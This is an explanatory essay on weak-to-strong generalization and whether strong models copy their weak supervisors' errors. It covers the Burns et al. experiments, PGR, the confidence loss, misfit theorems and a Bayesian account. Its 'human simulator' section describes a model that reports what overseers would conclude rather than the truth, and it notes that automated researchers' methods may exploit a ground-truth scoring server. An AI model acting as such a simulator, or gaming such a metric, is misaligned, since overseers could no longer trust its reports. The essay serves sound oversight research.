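# Whether strong models imitate their supervisor's errors, and which weak supervisor best stands in for humans

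## Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model learns a task only from the labels of a less capable supervisor, some of which are wrong, and becomes more accurate than the supervisor. Researchers care about it because people may soon have to supervise AI systems that outperform them. Most of their experiments use a small language model in place of those people. But human mistakes may be easier for a large model to imitate than a small model's mistakes, in which case the experiments overstate how well human supervision will work.

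### Why some of the labels will be wrong

Developers steer today's chat assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and developers train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This method depends on people being able to tell a good response from a bad one.

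In the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when people cannot reliably judge a model's work. Suppose an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code. A person would struggle to judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant's answers about it are honest. The person could still give verdicts, but some would be wrong and nobody would know which ones.

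A model trained on such verdicts might learn to predict them, mistakes included, because the training rewards exactly that. But a model that can write complicated code presumably already has some internal representation of whether code meets a request. If so, the flawed labels only have to indicate which question the model should answer, and it can answer using what it learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text.

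### The experiment

There were no broadly superhuman models to supervise in 2023, so Burns and colleagues moved the problem down a level. A small model took the place of the humans and a large one took the place of the superhuman system. The experimenters had the correct labels, the ground truth, and kept them from the large model until it was time to score the result. The procedure has three steps:

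1. Take a small pretrained model and finetune it (train it further, on one task) with ground truth. This model is the *weak supervisor*. It then labels a fresh set of examples, imperfectly.
2. Finetune a large pretrained model on those imperfect labels. This is the *strong student*.
3. Finetune the same large model on ground truth instead. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of the best the large model could do on the task.

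In the simplest version of step 2, called *naive finetuning*, the student trains to reproduce the weak labels, with no correction for their errors. The language models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

To score a student, the authors defined the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the distance between weak supervisor and strong ceiling that the student covers:

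PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right on 60% of test items, the student on 70% and the ceiling model on 80%, the student has gained 10 points out of a possible 20, so PGR is 0.5. PGR would be 0 if the student gave the supervisor's answer every time, and 1 if it matched the ceiling model's accuracy.

Because PGR is a ratio, it can rank students differently than accuracy does. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues trained students on photographs labeled by AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. Another reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. The second student was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own ceiling.

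### What the 2023 experiments found

With naive finetuning, students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing of models, but by how much depended heavily on the task.

The best results came from 22 language datasets, converted into two-way choices about matters such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Even the weakest supervisors paired with far larger students gave a PGR above 0.2. PGR rose with student size and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, PGR fell as student size increased for a given supervisor. It was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size.

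Results were worst on reward modelling, where the student had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people had preferred. It usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest to how developers align their models, so it probably deserves more weight than the language benchmarks. But it is an odd test of whether models imitate human errors, because the ground truth is itself a record of human preferences, and a student that reproduced human misjudgments would score higher.

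Burns and colleagues concluded that naive RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They also found that simple additions helped. The most relevant here is the *confidence loss*, an extra training term that rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than naive finetuning when the student was small. OpenAI also acknowledged in its announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that the method still failed on ChatGPT preference data.

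Researchers still use this set-up, now with newer models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods on a chat preference dataset and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. A team of Claude agents, free to invent their own methods, reached 0.97 in five days. In its summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic writes that the weak model "stands in for humans".

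A PGR of 0.97 would be close to a solution if that substitution held, but there are reasons for caution. The agents could submit unlimited predictions to a server that computed PGR from the ground truth, and no such server will exist for people judging work they do not understand. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspected a fault in their trial, but they also observed that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data. The supervisor's pattern of errors is one such feature. A method with a PGR of 0.78 estimates how the weak model's error rate varies from item to item, using clues such as the weak model's confidence. Wen and colleagues did not test whether the same estimate would work for a person's errors.

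### The human simulator

The fear that a model might learn to predict its supervisor is older than these experiments. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the security cameras will show. Its developers train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using answers from people who watch the video. This training could produce two different question-answerers. The *direct translator* translates what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. When the person is right, both give the same answer and training rewards them equally. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake and the person labels the scene "safe", only the simulator's answer matches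 the label, so training rewards only the simulator.

This pressure is strong when labels are poor. If a supervisor labelled 1,000 training items and got 60% right, naive finetuning would penalise a student that answered every item truthfully for contradicting the 400 wrong labels, while a student that perfectly simulated the supervisor would contradict none.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set human error aside. They noted that any systematic error could favour the simulator, but thought developers might be able to make errors extremely rare, and discussed rates as low as one in a billion. Their main concern was that training might produce the simulator even with perfect labels, since the labels would not distinguish the two. Supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments make far more errors. AlexNet was wrong on 43% of its photographs, and students still improved on it.

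Burns and colleagues accepted that a naive student with unlimited training data should eventually imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Their students trained only briefly on limited data. The gains therefore depend on imitation staying incomplete, and some theorists base their explanations on this. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists one such account, in which training stops before the student has fully absorbed the teacher's errors.

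### The case against small models as stand-ins

If incomplete imitation produces the gains, they depend heavily on how readily the student represents, and so learns to reproduce, its supervisor's answers. Burns and colleagues called this *imitation saliency*. Future models will probably be very good at predicting people, especially if they learn from human text as current ones do. The GPT-4 students had no comparable preparation for predicting a small classifier. Copying the supervisor may therefore be easier to avoid in the experiment than it will be when humans supervise future models, and Burns and colleagues warned that this "may inflate generalization performance today".

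Written out as an argument, the worry runs:

1. Strong students find small models' errors hard to imitate.
2. Human errors are systematic (they recur on recognisable kinds of item), and a very capable model can predict them easily.
3. Students that can easily imitate their supervisor's errors do so.

Therefore, results with small-model supervisors overstate what human supervision will achieve.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If students already copied small models' errors easily, the published PGRs would already reflect the damage. If human errors were unpredictable, a student could average them out as noise. And if students could predict the errors but still answered correctly, that ability would do no harm.

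How well a supervisor teaches depends on which errors it makes, not how many. Two supervisors that are each right 60% of the time may be very different teachers if one errs at random and the other errs on every long question. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that, for a simplified class of students, only the part of a supervisor's error that passes to the student matters, and that this can change which supervisor is best.

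The 2023 study's evidence for the claim about small models is that larger students repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. That may hold only for particular pairs of models. The forum post *weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that a strong enough student with enough data must eventually learn a weak supervisor's errors. It adds that mimicry would be easy if the student's pretraining text included much of the supervisor's output.

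The claim about human errors involves more extrapolation. Pretraining on human text should make a model good at predicting people in general, but the relevant errors are those people will make when judging work beyond their ability, and there is no record yet of people supervising broadly superhuman systems. Burns and colleagues forecast that superhuman models may easily imitate human errors, and that those errors may also differ in kind from the ones small models make today.

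A model that can imitate its supervisor will not necessarily do so. It may represent the truth as well as it predicts people, and most of the labels fit both. Burns and colleagues conjectured that of two students equally good at a task, the better imitator would generalize worse, "at least with the naive finetuning method", and tested this on artificially corrupted labels. The qualification matters because techniques such as the confidence loss are designed to discourage imitation and might weaken the link. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) still lists the copying of easily learned errors among the limitations of its method.

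Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows that human supervision would recover less of the gap than supervision by a small model, but it doesn't show how much less. Human supervision might recover only slightly less, or it might recover almost none of the gap.

Burns and colleagues gave a second reason why their results might be too optimistic. Many of the language tasks probably appear in some form in the pretraining text, which may make the strong model's knowledge of them unusually easy to draw out. Using human labellers would not remove this problem. The photograph experiment partly addressed it, because its students had never seen a classification label before AlexNet's.

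"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" proposes testing imitation saliency more directly by having people with limited knowledge, such as third graders, label data for the strongest available models, then checking whether the results resemble those with small-model supervisors. It leaves that experiment to future work.

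## What makes a supervisor's errors easy or hard to imitate

A supervisor's *error structure* is which items it gets wrong, not how many. If human errors are easier to imitate than a small model's, it is because the two differ in error structure.

### Kinds of error

Suppose a supervisor sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Its errors are *random* if every review has the same chance of getting a wrong label, as with typing slips, and *item-dependent* if the chance varies from review to review. Burns and colleagues described their small models' errors as item-dependent (their term is "instance-dependent") and thought them much harder to deal with than random ones.

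Describing a small model's errors as random may be misleading. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) treats a weak model's label as a fixed function of the item. If the model mislabels certain reviews, labelling them again would produce the same errors.

*Systematic* error recurs on a recognisable kind of item. A supervisor that reads sarcasm literally will mark sarcastic criticism as praise, and anyone who knows this can predict the mistake from the review. Item-dependent error need not be systematic. A program could turn the text of each review into a scrambled number and flip the correct label whenever the number ends in 0, 1 or 2. The text would completely determine which labels are wrong, but the errors would look random to a student that does not know the scrambling rule.

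Supervisors may also err only on hard items, as people might when they supervise a model more capable than themselves. The effect on the student depends on how the supervisor labels the items it cannot judge. If it guesses between two labels, it will get about half of the hard items right, but if it uses a rule of thumb that fails on hard items, it will get nearly all of them wrong. An overall error rate of 30% could come from guessing on 60% of the items or from using such a rule on 30% of them.

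### Easy for which student?

How easily an error pattern can be imitated depends on the student. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a very crude rule labels every document containing "incredible" as positive and every document containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves the others unlabelled. A student that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, and it then repeats every mistake the rule makes. Another student is a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that converts sentences into lists of numbers reflecting their meaning. Trained on the same labels, it becomes more accurate than the rule, and it also does reasonably well on documents that contain neither word.

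A student may also be able to learn a pattern that it doesn't already represent. Suppose one supervisor errs on every review that mentions a child actor, and another errs on every review whose word count is a multiple of seven. A large language model could probably learn either pattern from enough examples. But it almost certainly represents child actors already, because pretraining text discusses them, while tracking whether a word count is a multiple of seven would have been of little use in pretraining. The child-actor errors are more *salient* to the model, so it should learn them from fewer labels.

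Because weak-to-strong experiments usually train students only briefly, salience may matter more in them than learnability does.

### One thousand reviews

A small example shows how much the structure of a supervisor's errors matters when the error rate is fixed. A supervisor labels 1,000 reviews with 70% accuracy, so 300 labels are wrong. The student sorts the reviews into groups it can recognise, such as plain praise, plain criticism and sarcastic criticism, and gives each group the label the supervisor used most often for it. All the reviews in a group have the same correct label, so the student would score 100% if it were trained on ground truth. This score is the strong ceiling.

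| Where the 300 wrong labels fall | Student's true accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random over all 1,000 reviews | 100% | 1 |
| On all 300 reviews in a recognisable group | 70% | 0 |
| On 300 of the 500 reviews in a recognisable group | 50% | −0.67 |
| On 300 of the 750 reviews in a recognisable group | 100% | 1 |

When the supervisor's errors are scattered, most labels in every group are correct, so the student doesn't learn the mistakes. But if the supervisor mislabels all 300 sarcastic reviews, the student learns that sarcastic criticism is positive and is exactly as accurate as its supervisor. If there are 500 sarcastic reviews and the supervisor mislabels 300 of them, the student gets all 500 wrong, including the 200 that the supervisor got right. If there are 750, the 450 correct labels outnumber the 300 wrong ones, and the student makes no mistakes.

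A student that applies a strict majority rule will imitate the supervisor's errors if most of the labels are wrong within some group it can tell apart. Its accuracy is therefore very sensitive to the size of the group. It would be about 40% with 599 sarcastic reviews and 100% with 601. A real student would not follow this rule strictly, so its accuracy would change less abruptly.

The second and third rows also show a weakness in one natural measure of imitation, *error agreement*, which is how often the student repeats the supervisor's answer on items the supervisor got wrong. Error agreement is 100% in both rows, although one student is 20 points less accurate than the other. The measure leaves out the mistakes a student adds when it extends its supervisor's error to new items.

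Changing the student can change the result as much as changing the errors does. Suppose the supervisor that mislabels all 300 sarcastic reviews also labels 400 plainly negative reviews correctly. A student that groups both kinds together as criticism has 700 reviews, 300 of them with wrong labels. It learns the majority label, which is correct, and scores 100%. The student that treated sarcasm as a separate group scored only 70% with the same labels, because every label in that group was wrong.

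The opposite can happen too. In the group of 500, a student that could pick out exactly the 300 reviews the supervisor got wrong would copy the supervisor perfectly and score 70% instead of 50%. A student that treated every review as its own group would memorise all the labels, including random errors. Extra ability can therefore increase or decrease imitation, depending on whether it helps the student separate the wrong labels from the right ones.

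The example assumes that the student can represent the correct answer and has plenty of data. If each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, most labels in a group of five reviews will be wrong about 16% of the time, just by bad luck. In a group of 51, the chance is well under 1%. The example also assumes that the student starts with no preference between the truth and the supervisor's mistake. Pretrained models do have such preferences, and with brief training these could lead a student to the truth even where most labels are wrong, or to the mistake even where most are right.

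Lang and colleagues proved a more general result on the same principle. Instead of fixed groups, they used *neighbourhoods*, such as a text and its fluent paraphrases, and assumed that the student usually gives neighbours the same label. If wrongly labelled items have many correctly labelled neighbours, a student that copies the wrong labels will also get many of those neighbours wrong, and training penalises those errors.

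The *expansion coefficient*, c, measures how widely the neighbours of wrongly labelled items spread among the correctly labelled ones. For any sizeable share of the wrongly labelled items, their neighbours must make up more than c times that share of the correctly labelled items. Suppose c is 0.5 and the supervisor has given 300 wrong labels and 700 right ones. A student that copied all 300 errors and always gave neighbours the same label would contradict more than 350 correct labels, whereas a truthful student would contradict only the 300 wrong ones. Training would therefore favour the truthful student. With these label counts, c has to exceed three sevenths, or about 0.43, for this to happen.

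The proof also requires the supervisor to be right more than half the time within each class. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) summarises when the student's true error can fall well below the supervisor's: c must be large, and the student must disagree with few of the weak labels and rarely give neighbours different labels. Lang and colleagues found evidence for expansion on real data, though they call their experiments limited in scope. A systematic error could easily violate this condition. Paraphrases of a sarcastic review tend to be sarcastic too, so a supervisor that misreads one will probably misread the others, leaving few correctly labelled neighbours to keep the student from copying the error.

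### Measuring what the student fails to copy

For tasks where the answer is a number, there is a neat formula for how much the student gains. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured error as the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. They called the average squared difference between the trained student and its supervisor the *misfit*. Their main theorem is:

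student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to fit the supervisor's labels. The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth and that training finds whichever of the student's available functions fits the weak labels most closely. It also assumes that these functions form a *convex* set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. The set is convex if developers freeze a pretrained network and train only a final linear layer.

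The proof treats the truth, the supervisor and the student as points, with squared distance standing for error. The student is the available point closest to the supervisor, and the truth is another available point. By convexity, every point on the segment between the student and the truth is also available. The angle at the student must therefore be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise some point on that segment would be closer to the supervisor than the student is. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the theorem.

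Suppose two people score handwritten essays, and a student model learns from their scores but is given only typed transcripts. Alice overrates long essays by 1 point and underrates short ones by 1. She also overrates neat handwriting by 2 points and underrates untidy handwriting by 2. If half the essays are long, half are neat, and length is unrelated to neatness, her average squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. Bob has the same biases with the sizes swapped, 2 points for length and 1 for handwriting, so his error is also 5.

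The student can see how long an essay is, so it copies the length bias. If nothing in the transcripts reveals the handwriting, the student can't copy the handwriting bias and can at best average over it. Its error is 1² = 1 when trained on Alice's scores and 2² = 4 when trained on Bob's. The misfit is 4 with Alice and 1 with Bob, so the gain equals the misfit in both cases. The two supervisors are equally accurate, but Alice is a much better teacher for this student because more of her error is of a kind the student can't represent.

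Charikar and colleagues tested the formula on synthetic data, predictions of molecular properties, English essay scores and French reviews, training only the final layer. The gain was close to the misfit in the synthetic and molecular experiments, and the language tasks largely followed the same trend. They also used the formula to choose among students trained by different weak models, picking the student with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. This method found the best student on two of the three molecular datasets. The formula was much less reliable for estimating the error itself. On one dataset, the estimate for the chosen student was below −0.89, although an average of squares can't be negative, and the actual error was 1.39.

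The formula also does not carry over directly to accuracy. In the earlier example, the supervisor mislabelled 300 of the 500 sarcastic reviews. If a correct label scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a student trained with squared error would predict the group's average label, 0.4. Within the group, the supervisor's error is 0.6, the misfit is 0.24 and the student's error is 0.36, as the theorem requires. But if the student has to choose a label, 0.4 rounds to 0, the wrong label, for all 500 reviews. Over all 1,000 reviews, the student has a lower squared error than the supervisor (0.18 against 0.30) but also a lower accuracy (50% against 70%).

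In the regression setting that Charikar and colleagues studied, any failure to fit the supervisor moves the student towards the truth, so only the amount of misfit matters. They noted that in classification, the kind of disagreement might matter too.

### Equal errors, different students

*Accuracy Is Not Value* extends this analysis to students that cannot fully represent the truth. It divides a supervisor's error into a transmitted part, which the student can represent and therefore copies, and a filtered part, which it cannot. For a student that fits the labels as closely as a linear model can:

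student's error = error with ground-truth labels + transmitted error

Suppose the correct essay scores depend partly on diagrams that the transcripts leave out, so that even a student trained on ground truth has an error of 2. Alice's student now has an error of 3 and Bob's has an error of 6. Bob's own error is still 5, so his scores are more accurate than those of the student trained on them.

The paper also proves that knowing the size of every supervisor's error, and how much each pair of supervisors' errors overlap, is not enough to determine the student's error. With enough room for errors both inside and outside what the student can represent, a supervisor with an error of 5 could still produce a student with any error from 2 to 7. Pooling supervisors according to their accuracy can therefore go badly wrong, because it gives little weight to a supervisor whose errors are large, even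 if the student would filter nearly all of them out.

In general, an experimenter without ground truth cannot determine which of the supervisor's errors the student will inherit, even with unlimited data. The paper proves this with two imaginary worlds that produce identical observations. Each item has three independent properties, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v. The supervisor's label is always 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z.

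In one world the correct answer is u/2 + v. The supervisor was right about v and the student drops it, so error rises from 3.25 for the supervisor to 4.25 for the student. In the other world the correct answer is −u/2 − v. The supervisor had the sign of v wrong, so dropping v reduces error from 11.25 to 8.25. The items, labels, student and misfit are the same in both worlds, yet training on the labels makes the student worse than its supervisor in the first and better in the second. Without some ground truth, no method for telling whether training helped can be right more than half the time in both worlds.

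If the student can fully represent the truth, this problem disappears, because the gain equals the misfit, which we can measure. But even if we know how much each student has improved on its supervisor, we cannot tell which student is best, because we do not know the supervisors' own errors.

Given these results, equal accuracy is a weak reason to treat a small model as a substitute for people. A model and a person who each get 30% of items wrong could differ as Alice and Bob do. Collecting more human labels would reveal the difference only if some of the items also had trustworthy answers.

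### From linear students to language models

The formulas above describe students that fit the labels as closely as they can. *Accuracy Is Not Value* also covers linear students whose training stops early, which show more clearly how salience differs from learnability. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model in small steps, and a linear model trained this way learns some features much faster than others. Suppose each step closes 10% of the remaining distance along a strong feature but only 0.1% along a weak one. After 50 steps, the student has copied over 99% of an error along the strong feature and about 5% of an error along the weak one. After 5,000 steps, it has copied over 99% of both, so both errors are learnable, but only the error along the strong feature is salient enough for a briefly trained student to copy.

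If training stops early, a student can in principle have a PGR above 1, because the supervisor's error can cancel the student's own. Suppose the right answer is 1 and the student only moves halfway from 0 to its label. The strong ceiling, which is the student trained on ground truth, answers 0.5. The same student trained by a supervisor that answers 2 will answer 1, which is correct.

Later theory has removed some of the restrictions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the misfit result to cross-entropy, the training loss most classifiers use. The extension still requires a convex set of functions, which Mulgund and Pabbaraju acknowledge may be missing in most practical cases. They also prove a weaker version for mixtures of several strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models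 grows.

Other theorists study *random feature* models, networks whose inner layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that such a student can improve at the best possible rate as data grows, even when its supervisor does not improve. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that the student's error can shrink as the square of the supervisor's. They also found that the improvement can be smaller or vanish, depending on conditions such as when training stops. Large gains are therefore possible even in very simple models that have no pretrained knowledge of the task.

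It's unclear how much of this applies to a finetuned language model. Finetuning usually changes the inner layers as well as the last one, so there is no fixed boundary between errors the student can represent and errors it can't. A large network can often fit arbitrary training labels if it is trained for long enough. The misfit theorem would then not guarantee any gain, because the student would fit every error. Students in real experiments gain anyway, so the theorem must leave out something that matters, such as how briefly they are trained.

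Charikar and colleagues added a nonlinear step after the final layer, which breaks the convexity assumption. The gain still closely matched the misfit, though they kept the inner layers frozen.

There is also little evidence yet on how often accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value to the student in practice. In one simulation in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. All the paper's experiments are synthetic, and it leaves to future work whether real supervisors behave this way.

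### A Bayesian account

Another description of the same phenomenon, which does not depend on linear models, treats the student as a Bayesian reasoner. The student starts with a set of hypotheses about how the supervisor produces labels, gives each a prior probability, and raises the probability of those that predict the labels best. On this account, the student surpasses its supervisor when none of its hypotheses matches the supervisor's particular pattern of correct and incorrect labels.

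Suppose 90% of a weak supervisor's answers are good and 10% are bad. The student has only two hypotheses, that answers are almost always good and that they are almost always bad. Neither is correct, but the first fits the supervisor's answers far better, so the student learns to produce good answers almost all the time. If it also had the hypothesis that 90% of answers are good, it would eventually favor that one and produce bad answers as often as its supervisor. The student does better than its supervisor because it lacks the true hypothesis, even though Bayesian methods normally perform worse when the true hypothesis is missing.

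A student could have a richer set of hypotheses than its supervisor, including separate ones for good and bad answers, and still lack one for a 90–10 mixture of the two. The student may need to be much stronger than the supervisor before it can imitate the supervisor exactly, which would explain why imitation is not automatic even for large students.

The effect of the matching hypothesis on the student depends on how the student chooses its answers. If it samples answers in proportion to their probability, as chatbots commonly do, it will reproduce the 10% of bad ones. If it always gives the most probable answer, and the bad answers occur at random, it will never give a bad one. Always giving the most probable answer doesn't prevent systematic errors, though, because a hypothesis that predicts which items the supervisor gets wrong makes the wrong answer the most probable one on those items.

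Such a hypothesis can become the more probable one after few labels. Suppose the supervisor that is right on 70% of reviews follows a specific pattern of errors. One hypothesis is that each label is correct with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. The other is that the supervisor follows this pattern, which predicts every label with certainty. Ten typical labels, seven right and three wrong, have a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022, under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. Every ten labels therefore shift the odds towards imitation by a factor of about 450. Even if the student started with odds of a trillion trillion to one against the pattern, about 90 labels would make the two hypotheses equally probable.

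In this picture, learnability is whether the student has the hypothesis at all, and salience is the prior probability the student assigns to it. A pattern the student has never represented may have a prior so low that no realistic dataset would overcome it. Stronger students should have more of the relevant hypotheses, so their advantage over the supervisor should eventually disappear, but the account doesn't include an estimate of how strong a student would have to be. Finetuning isn't Bayesian updating, so the figure of 90 labels illustrates the logic and isn't a forecast for any real model.

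One proposed remedy is to treat the weak labels as weaker evidence than ordinary observations. Weakening each label by the same amount only delays imitation, since enough weak evidence still adds up. The labels' total influence has to be limited, with later ones counting for progressively less. In the example, a limit equivalent to 50 ordinary labels would leave the imitating hypothesis much less probable than the alternative. But if the student had started with odds of only a thousand to one against imitation, the two hypotheses would be equally probable after the equivalent of about 11. A developer would therefore need some idea of how salient the supervisor's errors were before choosing the limit.

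## Do strong models imitate the errors of small models?

The case against using small models as stand-ins for humans starts from the claim that small models' errors are hard for strong students to imitate. Burns and colleagues tested this claim by comparing students' answers with their supervisors' on held-out items. The students repeated many of their supervisors' errors, though larger students repeated fewer.

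### Agreement and error agreement

*Agreement* is the share of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Burns and colleagues also calculated it separately for the items the supervisor got right and for the items it got wrong. Agreement on the items it got wrong is called *error agreement*.

Suppose a supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 two-choice items right. Its student gives the same answer on 665 of those 700, and on 180 of the 300 that the supervisor gets wrong. Overall agreement is 84.5% and error agreement is 60%. The student corrects 120 of the supervisor's mistakes and makes 35 new ones, so its accuracy is 78.5%.

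With naive finetuning, students' overall agreement with their supervisors was high, often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. In those cases, students must have repeated some errors, because a student that repeated none could agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right. The pattern held on language tasks, chess and reward modelling, and for models of every size.

Surprisingly, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, even though they have more capacity to fit the weak labels and are trained to fit them. On the language tasks, the drop was especially strong on items the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared when the researchers calculated agreement from the students' probabilities instead of their final answers. Reward modelling showed similar trends.

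Burns and colleagues write that these students did not use early stopping, but their appendix describes stopping language-task students' training when they best matched the weak labels on held-out items. This inconsistency probably doesn't explain the result. Stopping at the best match should favour imitation, if anything, and the reward-modelling students showed the same trend after one full pass through the training data with no early stopping.

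### Overfitting before the first epoch ends

A student trained by a weak supervisor can get worse before it has seen any example twice, if it learns patterns in the supervisor's errors that carry over to new items. Models usually overfit in a different way, by memorising training examples they have seen many times.

On reward modelling, the student's true accuracy typically rose throughout training when student and supervisor were close in size, but when the gap was large it often rose at first and then fell, well before the end of the first epoch. To measure the effect of this decline, Burns and colleagues used the ground truth to find when each student was most accurate. Stopping there instead of at the end raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels, which needs no ground truth, raised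 PGR by only about 5 points on the language tasks.

These figures may be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. The method is also unusable in practice, because it requires the ground truth, and anyone who had that could train on it.

Large students overfit to their supervisors' errors but also repeat fewer of them, possibly because they start with a strong tendency towards the right answers and drift towards the supervisor's errors as training continues. Error agreement at the end of training depends on both the starting point and the drift. If this explanation is right, large students can learn small models' errors and would probably repeat more of them after longer training.

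### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues designed the confidence loss to slow this drift. For each training item it is:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

Here f is the student's probability that the label is 1, w is the supervisor's probability, and h is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the student's prediction moves away from the target. The weight α on the student's own prediction rises from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The rounding threshold adjusts so that half the items in each batch round to 1, which suits these tasks because their two classes are balanced.

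The formula is equivalent to training on a single blended target, (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose the supervisor assigns a review a 20% chance of being positive, and the student classifies it as positive. Naive finetuning would pull the student towards 0.2. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8.

Once α passes 0.5, the target is always on the same side of 50% as the student's rounded answer, even if the weak label is completely confident in the opposite answer. The weak label can then change only how confident the target is. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training.

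With the confidence loss, PGR rose substantially on the language tasks. Students also agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Overfitting shrank too. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, early stopping based on ground truth rather than weak labels added about 15 points of PGR under naive finetuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

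In a few of the most successful settings, the student agreed with its supervisor less often than it answered correctly. On a two-choice task, this happens exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. So in the other settings, students usually repeated at least half of those errors, even with a loss designed to prevent it. Small models' errors can't be very hard to repeat, though a student that guessed on those items would also repeat about half.

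The loss strengthens the student's current predictions whether or not they are correct, so it helps only if they are more accurate than the weak labels. Other ways of discouraging imitation helped much less. Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay or dropout, two standard methods of limiting overfitting. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students worse at reproducing them, especially early in training, but didn't improve the students' final performance, so making the supervisor harder to imitate is apparently not enough by itself.

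### Why larger students repeat fewer errors

The simplest explanation for larger students' lower error agreement is that they are right more often. A two-choice task has only one wrong answer per item, so error agreement is the student's error rate on the items the supervisor got wrong. Suppose a smaller student is right on 75% of items and a larger one on 90%, and their errors are independent of the supervisor's. Their error agreement will be 25% and 10%, even though neither student has imitated the supervisor.

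Chess is a better test because a position usually has many wrong moves, so a student can be wrong without repeating its supervisor's mistake. Larger students again agreed less with their supervisors. With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy stayed roughly flat as students grew, so higher accuracy can't explain the drop in agreement. Yet some students of much weaker supervisors did worse on the puzzles than the same models without finetuning, so bad labels can damage a student even if it doesn't copy them closely.

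Comparing the student with the same model trained on ground truth helps isolate copying on two-choice tasks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) made this comparison with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks. The supervisors had 1–3 billion parameters, and the students had 7–9 billion and trained with the confidence loss. On test items that the supervisor got wrong and the ground-truth model got right, the students were right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's error the other 28.1%. Some of these errors must come from ordinary variation between training runs, so the copying rate is probably a little lower.

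Copying the supervisor also has benefits. On items that the supervisor got right and the ground-truth model got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time, presumably because they had learned from the supervisor. A student that got right every item that either model got right would beat the usual strong ceiling by about 3 points.

The students trained only briefly on limited data, and their pretraining text lacked predictions from small models. Both may help explain why they imitated errors only partly. Neither explains the trend with student size well, because Burns and colleagues used the same training schedule and pretraining data for students of every size. Limited training could explain the trend only if larger models needed more labels than smaller ones to learn the same errors.

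### Evidence from distillation

Researchers met the same difficulty earlier in *knowledge distillation*, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so it had the capacity to match the teacher perfectly.

A student model trained to read handwritten digits learned its teacher's errors almost completely. The teacher had learned from only 200 images and was right about 85% of the time. With enough of the teacher's labels, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images and was no more accurate.

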